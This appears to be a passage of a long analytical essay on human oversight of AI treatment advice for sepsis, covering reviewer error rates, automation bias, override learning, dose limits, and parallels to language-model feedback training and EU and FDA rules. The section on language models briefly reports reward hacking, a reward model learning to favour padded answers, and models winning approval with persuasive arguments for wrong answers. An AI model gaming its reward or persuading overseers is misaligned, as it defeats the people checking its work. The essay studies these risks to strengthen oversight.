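Festor and colleagues measured both errors in a study of 38 intensive care doctors treating simulated sepsis patients. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The researchers wrote the recommendations, so the study tested neither a language model nor a trained policy. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

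The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's headline figure of 92 per cent also counts doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion. At rates of 83 and 29 per cent, reviewers would let through 8 or 9 of the 50 harmful recommendations in the example and reject about 275 sound ones.

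Reviewers on a real ward may catch a smaller share of unsafe recommendations than the doctors in the study did. Those doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively, and a third of the recommendations they reviewed were unsafe. A moderately wrong dose that appears once in twenty recommendations is harder to notice.

In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the bedside nurse argued for accepting the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, were persuaded. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent), so a hospital that lets junior doctors approve recommendations needs to have a senior doctor available.

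### What explanations add

Designers hope explanations will help doctors spot bad recommendations. The doctors in the simulation saw four kinds of explanation: how much better the program rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the measurements that counted most, and the most influential training cases. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to record where 19 of these doctors looked.

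Festor and colleagues found that doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance with so few doctors. Doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice. They seem to have noticed the strange dose without investigating what had produced it.

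In a larger experiment using real recommendations from the AI Clinician, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with the measurements that had most influenced it. Fluid doses differed from unaided prescriptions for the same patients by 90 mL per hour when doctors saw the AI dose alone, and by 85 mL per hour when they also saw the measurements. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without the measurements.

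Part of the 90 mL difference is probably noise, because two groups of doctors will differ somewhat even if nothing influences them. Seeing other doctors' doses produced a 70 mL difference, which was not statistically significant. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that the advice changed prescriptions but not whether it improved them.

Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, and their general attitude to AI did not predict how closely they followed the system's recommended doses. A hospital therefore can't use reviewers' stated opinions to identify those who trust the system too much.

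### Following part of the advice

Clinicians often adopt only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients each, and received advice from a retrained AI Clinician for three of those patients. The researchers chose cases in which the policy disagreed with usual practice. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and twelve negotiated, taking some parts and changing or delaying others. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of the advice. Clinicians made the same choice as the policy 42 per cent of the time with the advice and 33 per cent without it.

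Some of the clinicians' objections exposed real faults. One clinician compared the recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient. The figure came from dose levels that the designers had set by how often each dose appeared in the records. Eleven clinicians wanted results from bedside tests that the policy had no access to, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

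Other objections would also have blocked good advice. Eight clinicians expected the system to repeat the guidelines, and five judged it by their own practice. A policy can improve care only where it departs from what clinicians already do, so rejecting every departure removes its benefit along with its errors.

Negotiation also produces treatment plans that nobody has evaluated. If the policy recommends norepinephrine but the clinician gives fluid first and waits two hours, the policy's estimated value no longer applies. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) proposes choosing recommendations on the assumption that people will follow only some of them. Suppose norepinephrine has a value of 80 if the clinician also follows the next recommendation and 50 if she doesn't, while fluid has a value of 70 either way. If she follows the next recommendation 60 per cent of the time, the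 expected value of norepinephrine is 68, so the system should recommend fluid. Norepinephrine is the better recommendation only if she follows the next one more than two thirds of the time.

### Poor advice in difficult cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the advice is often wrong. Its treatment model finds the 100 most similar four-hour blocks in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest hospital mortality among them. In records from 6,928 patients, the estimated value of the model's recommendations was higher overall than that of the clinicians' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

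The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment without seeing the system's advice. The table shows how often physicians chose a top-rated treatment, and how often they would have done so if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Physicians' choices | Always following |
|---|---|---|
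| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also did 9 points better than unaided physicians, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment is therefore good evidence that physician review can improve on weak advice, but only suggestive evidence that weak advice helps physicians.

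Physicians who saw the system's recommendations chose its exact treatment 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unaided physicians, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But with poor advice they also tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor, and these choices were often among the best. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. With only six cases, though, the quality of the nearby choices may depend on how close the experts' favourite treatments happened to be to the system's mistakes.

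Offering several options, as set-valued policies do, did not help here. Some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing treatments with similar confidence.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict way to measure it by counting how often wrong advice overturns a judgement that was right at first. This excludes cases where the clinician would have made the same mistake alone.

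In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions before seeing the model's answers and citations, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

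When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician already inclined to accept an answer may also judge its sources generously. Still, a citation that only seems to support a wrong answer could make review less effective.

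Training may not prevent the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues also tested a language model, ChatGPT-4o, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. One group received correct suggestions for six diagnostic cases, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of them. Participants could choose whether to use the suggestions, and about 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

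The group with flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the three correct suggestions helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so some of that loss may come from not getting correct suggestions on those cases, and the rest from being misled by the flawed ones.

Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was neither a language model nor a treatment policy. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

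These figures don't apply directly to sepsis doses. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong one seem right, whereas intensive care doctors already disagree about doses and may hold their own views more firmly. Doctors deferred less in the sepsis experiments, but the unsafe doses in the simulation were also easier to recognise than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

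### Designs that may help

One common proposal is to make clinicians record their own plan before they see the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with a language model and 70 physicians. Those who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference (3.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher.

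This is weak evidence against having physicians decide before they see the model's answer as a safeguard. The model alone scored higher than either group, so deferring to it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant errors. The model also seems to have been influenced by physicians' answers when they came first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, which makes its second opinion less useful.

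Another option is to show how much evidence supports each treatment. In one condition of *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, clinicians saw scores for five treatments and how often past clinicians had used each one. One clinician dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing how few others had done so. Another distrusted the display because common practice can be wrong. Agreement with the policy hardly changed. Because there were no agreed right answers, the study can't show whether the display helped clinicians reject bad advice.

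A more useful display would show the amount of evidence separately from the treatment's popularity. A clinician who reads "Three similar patients received this dose" can tell that the estimate is fragile, even if all three survived. The count would not show her whether the estimate is confounded, which can happen even with thousands of records.

Hard dose limits apply even when no one is paying attention. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four decisions that clinical experts considered unsafe and checked how often clinicians in the Boston records had made them. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

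| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 mL/hour | 37% |

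The researchers then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Out of 984,269 decisions, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe ones. The original policy would have made 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929, which is still 88 per cent of the clinicians' total. The penalty doesn't rule out unsafe treatments, because the policy can still choose one if the predicted later gain is more than 30 points. The estimated value was 90 for the retrained policy and 0 for clinicians, but these figures don't show whether the change was worthwhile, because on the AI Clinician's usual scale 0 would mean that half of the patients died.

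A hard limit removes the forbidden treatment from the list. The limit must be set carefully, because clinicians left more than half of the very low blood pressures untreated. They did this more often in patients with low lactate and low SOFA scores, and may have had good reason. When a recommendation breaks the limit, the system should withhold it and call a clinician rather than automatically substitute another dose.

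Dose limits and reviewers also tend to catch the same errors. Suppose 20 of the 50 harmful recommendations in the first example are extreme doses, and reviewers stop 18 of these and 17 of the other 30, so 15 pass review. Adding a limit that blocks all 20 extreme doses reduces that number to 13. The remaining errors are ordinary doses recommended for the wrong patient, which only someone who knows the patient can recognise.

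The effort of rejecting advice also affects how many errors reviewers correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If a clinician can accept a dose with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, the hospital is encouraging her to accept.

### When the system learns from overrides

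*Learning from Disagreement* proposes that hospitals log each override and use it to retrain the policy. The proposal is for chronic illness, where a clinician might manage 200 patients with heart failure and see similar recommendations for months, so repeated overrides can reveal a consistent reason. Treating a patient in septic shock provides far fewer chances to learn whether the clinician had a good reason for an override or made a mistake.

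In the first example, reviewers rejected 225 recommendations, of which 190 were sound. If the program treats every rejection as proof of an error, 84 per cent of its negative labels are wrong. It also learns that the 15 harmful recommendations clinicians accepted were good. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes this feedback loop, in which an algorithm relearns its own mistakes from clinicians who accepted them.

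Using patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' reactions brings back confounding by severity. If clinicians follow advice more readily for mildly ill patients, death will be more common after overrides even if the advice doesn't affect survival. A program that doesn't adjust for severity would then recommend its existing treatments more strongly.

Good advice can distort the records as well. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a successful tool changes the outcomes used to update it, so retraining may remove useful signals. If clinicians follow advice to treat falling blood pressure early and the patients survive, a model that doesn't account for the treatment may learn that falling pressure is harmless. If nearly all clinicians follow the advice, the new records contain few patients who received any other treatment.

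An AI's errors can also bias the impressions of the clinicians who review them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of an effective drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They then judged the drug more effective in those patients. If asked whether the classification was right, many might have confirmed the error.

To make overrides usable, the hospital should log the clinician's first plan, the system's recommendation, the treatment given and the clinician's reason for any difference. A reason such as "she is bleeding" identifies a fact missing from the system's state, whereas "we have no intensive care bed" describes a local constraint and is not evidence about the drug. Other clinicians should judge a random sample of recommendations without knowing which ones their colleagues accepted or what happened to the patients.

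The sample must include accepted advice, because that is where the missed errors are. In the example, only 15 of 775 accepted recommendations were harmful, so reviewers would have to examine about 520 to find ten, even if they recognised every harmful one. Where ethical, the hospital can also withhold the advice for randomly chosen patients. Comparing all the patients in each group, whether or not clinicians followed the advice, shows how giving the advice affects outcomes without relying on the reasons given for overrides.

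## What the clinical record implies for human oversight elsewhere

Developers of language models use human judgement in much the same way as designers of sepsis policies do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on a reward learned from their choices, as in the preference learning described earlier. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the method's weaknesses. Several are familiar from intensive care: people judge difficult work poorly, a persuasive answer can mislead them, and no single reward can represent people who want different things. The two fields now overlap. In 2026, Tan and colleagues learned a sepsis reward from comparisons between patients, and Murphy and Saenz trained a clinical language model that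 exploited its reward.

### When an expert's approval is evidence

An expert's approval is informative only if she approves good recommendations more often than bad ones. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation would have approved 17 per cent of the unsafe doses and 71 per cent of the safe ones. If 5 per cent of all recommendations were harmful, approval at those rates would reduce the harmful share to about 1.2 per cent of approved recommendations. If the doctors had approved 71 per cent of both kinds, the harmful share would have stayed at 5 per cent, however experienced the doctors were.

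Those unsafe doses were extreme, but the choice between more fluid and earlier norepinephrine is harder to judge. Even a trial found neither better, so a doctor's approval of either strategy is weak evidence that it will save more patients. The doctor can still catch some faults, such as a dose of fluid too small to matter, without knowing which treatment is best. Approval is therefore better evidence that a recommendation is free of the faults experts can see than that it will help.

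In any field that records outcomes, designers can test their experts by showing them old decisions without the results and asking which they would have approved. Designers should compare approved and rejected decisions of similar difficulty, since experts may approve mostly easy cases, which would have turned out well anyway.

### Tests that share the training data's faults

Testing a policy on records set aside before training exposes patterns that arose by chance in the training records, but it does not expose errors present in both sets, such as the misaligned blood pressures and the missing severity in the earlier examples.

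Comparing the program's rows with the original charts, or running a negative control, can still reveal such errors. Unlike scoring the program on held-out records, both checks use facts that played no part in training.

Developers of language models make the equivalent mistake if they test a reward model only on further comparisons by the same raters. Raters who overlook subtle errors in long answers will overlook them in the test set too, so a reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still reward those errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes using an AI system instead of people to supply the preferences. If the same system then grades the trained model, the test has the same flaw as Qin and colleagues' simulation, where one outcome model supplied both the rewards and the "expert" answers.

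### What a learned reward takes from its raters

A reward learned from a divided panel can turn a 60 to 40 split into the same recommendation for everyone. Whether that is a fault depends on why the panel is divided. If 11 raters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, so pooling their answers removes some of the error. If the split reflects different priorities, pooling imposes the majority's priorities on everyone. If all 11 share a mistaken habit, they will agree, and the reward will strongly favour the mistake.

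The clinical evidence is stronger on splits between experts than on their habits. The effect of a split follows from the arithmetic, and models trained separately on each of 11 Glasgow consultants' ratings disagreed about new patients. Li and colleagues' preference profile helped their system predict what clinicians would do next with a ventilator, but nobody has shown how often such a system passes on a habit that harms patients.

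*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that current methods often learn what correlates with people's feedback instead of what caused it. If raters prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the sample happen to be longer, a reward model could learn to favour length. The language model could then score higher by padding its answers. A sepsis program makes the same error if it treats low vasopressor doses as the clinicians' preference when they gave those doses only because their unit lacked the staff to place central lines.

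### Measuring the reviewer

A hospital can plant known errors in simulated cases to measure how often its reviewers accept harmful advice and how often they reject sound advice. If reviewers miss about 30 per cent of the errors, 80 planted errors are enough to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Adding 80 sound recommendations brings the test to 160 cases. At three minutes per case, it takes eight hours of clinicians' time, which a unit can spread over its whole staff.

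When a hospital tests reviewers by planting errors in the recommendations, they will probably catch a larger share of the planted errors than of real ones. Designers can plant only errors that somebody already knows to be errors, and reviewers catch those more easily than an ordinary dose recommended for the wrong patient. The measured rate also applies only to the screen, workload and error frequency tested, so the hospital should repeat the test when any of these changes. A bank whose staff approve an algorithm's loan decisions could run the same kind of test, with the same limitation.

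### Where the comparison breaks down

Medicine has advantages that most users of language models lack. Hospitals record whether each patient lived, but usually nobody records whether a person who followed a chatbot's legal advice won her case. Investigators can also randomise patients, as they did for vasopressin. A doctor who approves a dose is licensed and accountable for the decision, while a paid rater who compares two answers rarely learns the outcome of either.

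Medicine has recorded outcomes, trials and accountable experts, but these have protected patients less than one might expect. Deaths in the records partly reflect how ill patients were, as well as the treatment they received, and even qualified doctors would have approved some of the extreme doses. A field without these safeguards has even less reason to trust human approval, unless its errors are easier to see.

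Feedback comes faster in some other fields. A programmer can run code that a language model wrote, see within seconds whether it passes its tests, and do this repeatedly without harming anyone. Intensive care doctors never get feedback that fast. Developers can also let a language model produce new answers during training and ask people to rate them. Poor ratings then lower the value of any overrated kind of answer, a correction that offline learning lacks. The lessons about rarely tried treatments therefore apply less to language models trained this way.

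Persuasion is a greater danger with language models. A sepsis policy produces a dose, but a language model can also argue for its answer, and training on people's approval rewards a convincing argument whether or not the answer is right. Experiments with sepsis doses provide little evidence about this danger. The dermatology experiment is more relevant, because doctors gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

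### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state". For a device that controls norepinephrine, a safe state would have to mean something like holding the last dose and calling a nurse, because stopping the infusion might make the patient's blood pressure collapse.

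The article sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss and does not explicitly require anyone to measure them. It is more specific only about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, if a second reviewer with the same error rates worked independently and both had to approve, the number of harmful recommendations accepted would fall from 15 to four or five, but the number of sound ones rejected would rise from 190 to 342. Two doctors with the same training would probably miss many of the same errors, so the drop in harmful recommendations accepted would be smaller.

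There is some clinical evidence that human oversight can work. Doctors in the simulation stopped most of the extreme doses, and physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment chose far better treatments than the single recommendation they saw. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that the Act relies on oversight although "there is no evidence that it actually works". But these results come from invented or selected cases rather than a busy ward, which is a good reason to measure oversight in each place that depends on it.

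None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these systems as including those used in employment, education and migration. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance made the rules harder to follow than expected.

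Besides a delay, the trade body MedTech Europe had wanted a single route to compliance through device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it regrets that its members must comply with the AI Act as well. The amendment does let the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration expects

American rules turn on whether software counts as a medical device. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria:

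- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring or laboratory equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
- It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation for herself, so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

A sepsis policy would almost certainly count as a device. FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, and it lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt. A sepsis policy would not be exempt even if it offered several treatments, because FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the reasons for them. The agency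 gives examples of time-critical decisions but no limit in hours or minutes.

Even with a whole afternoon, a doctor could not tell from a recommendation that the program had averaged blood pressures over the wrong period. FDA recommends that developers describe their data, their validation results and any missing inputs, which might help her notice that the program has no data on fluid in the lungs. But the agency says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", so exempt software can depend on a clinician's review without anyone having measured how well clinicians catch its errors.

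The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Few decisions about fluid and vasopressors would qualify, because experts disagree about them so often.

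FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit in advance the changes it plans to make to a device after approval. The plan describes each kind of change, how the manufacturer will develop and validate it, and what effects it could have. Once FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. For a treatment policy, the validation method matters most. If the manufacturer planned to retrain the policy every three months and accept any version with a higher estimated value, every update would rely on the same confounded comparison.

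### Should regulators require randomised trials?

The main reason to require a trial is that the alternatives have predicted benefit poorly. For vasopressin, patient records suggested fewer deaths under the learned rule, but a large trial of starting vasopressin earlier found no improvement. That trial did not test the rule itself. A trial also measures the combined effect of the policy, the screen and the reviewing clinician, including the effect of any good advice the clinician rejects.

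The first objection to requiring trials is delay, because a trial needs about 16,100 patients to confirm that a policy saves two lives per hundred. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The warning is about regulation in general, not trials, but it applies to trials too.

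How much a delay costs depends on how likely the policy is to work. Suppose 10,000 patients a year could receive it, and a two-year trial would give it to half of them and reach the right answer:

| | Sceptical view | Hopeful view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it saves 2 lives per 100 patients | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that it makes no difference | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that it costs 2 lives per 100 patients | 20% | 10% |
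| Expected lives saved per year if everyone gets it now | 0 | 80 |
| Expected lives saved during the two-year trial | 0 | 80 |
| Expected lives saved per year after the trial, if hospitals adopt it only if it works | 40 | 100 |

On the sceptical view, the trial causes no extra deaths on average and saves 40 lives a year afterwards. On the hopeful view, immediate use would save 160 lives in the first two years and the trial only 80. The trial would then save 20 more lives a year than immediate use by keeping out harmful policies, so it would take four more years to make up the difference. The sceptical view fits the clinical record better, since estimated gains have often shrunk or disappeared under closer checks.

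Frequent updates strengthen the case against trials, because a result is less useful if the manufacturer replaces the treatment policy a year later. For generative AI devices, which would include sepsis systems built on language models, FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is a discussion paper and does not change FDA policy.

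That exchange could be reasonable for insulin, because glucose readings show a bad dose within hours. For sepsis, monitoring without a comparison group brings back the original problem. If mortality rises after an update, the cause may be a worse policy or sicker patients.

Hospitals could keep a comparison group by withholding the advice from a random tenth of patients. With 10,000 patients a year and mortality around 30 per cent, this would measure the policy's effect on mortality to within about 3 percentage points each year. If the manufacturer releases a new version every three months, the margin for each version is about 6 points, which would reveal a very large rise in deaths but not two extra deaths per hundred patients. Combining several versions narrows the margin, but the result then describes the manufacturer's updating process as a whole, and the average could be good even if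 one version was harmful.

Cost is a harder obstacle for hospitals that build their own systems. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Separate rules could make a trial cheaper, but the centres would still have to test the same policy together, because a single centre with 300 suitable septic shock patients a year would need more than 50 years to enrol 16,100.
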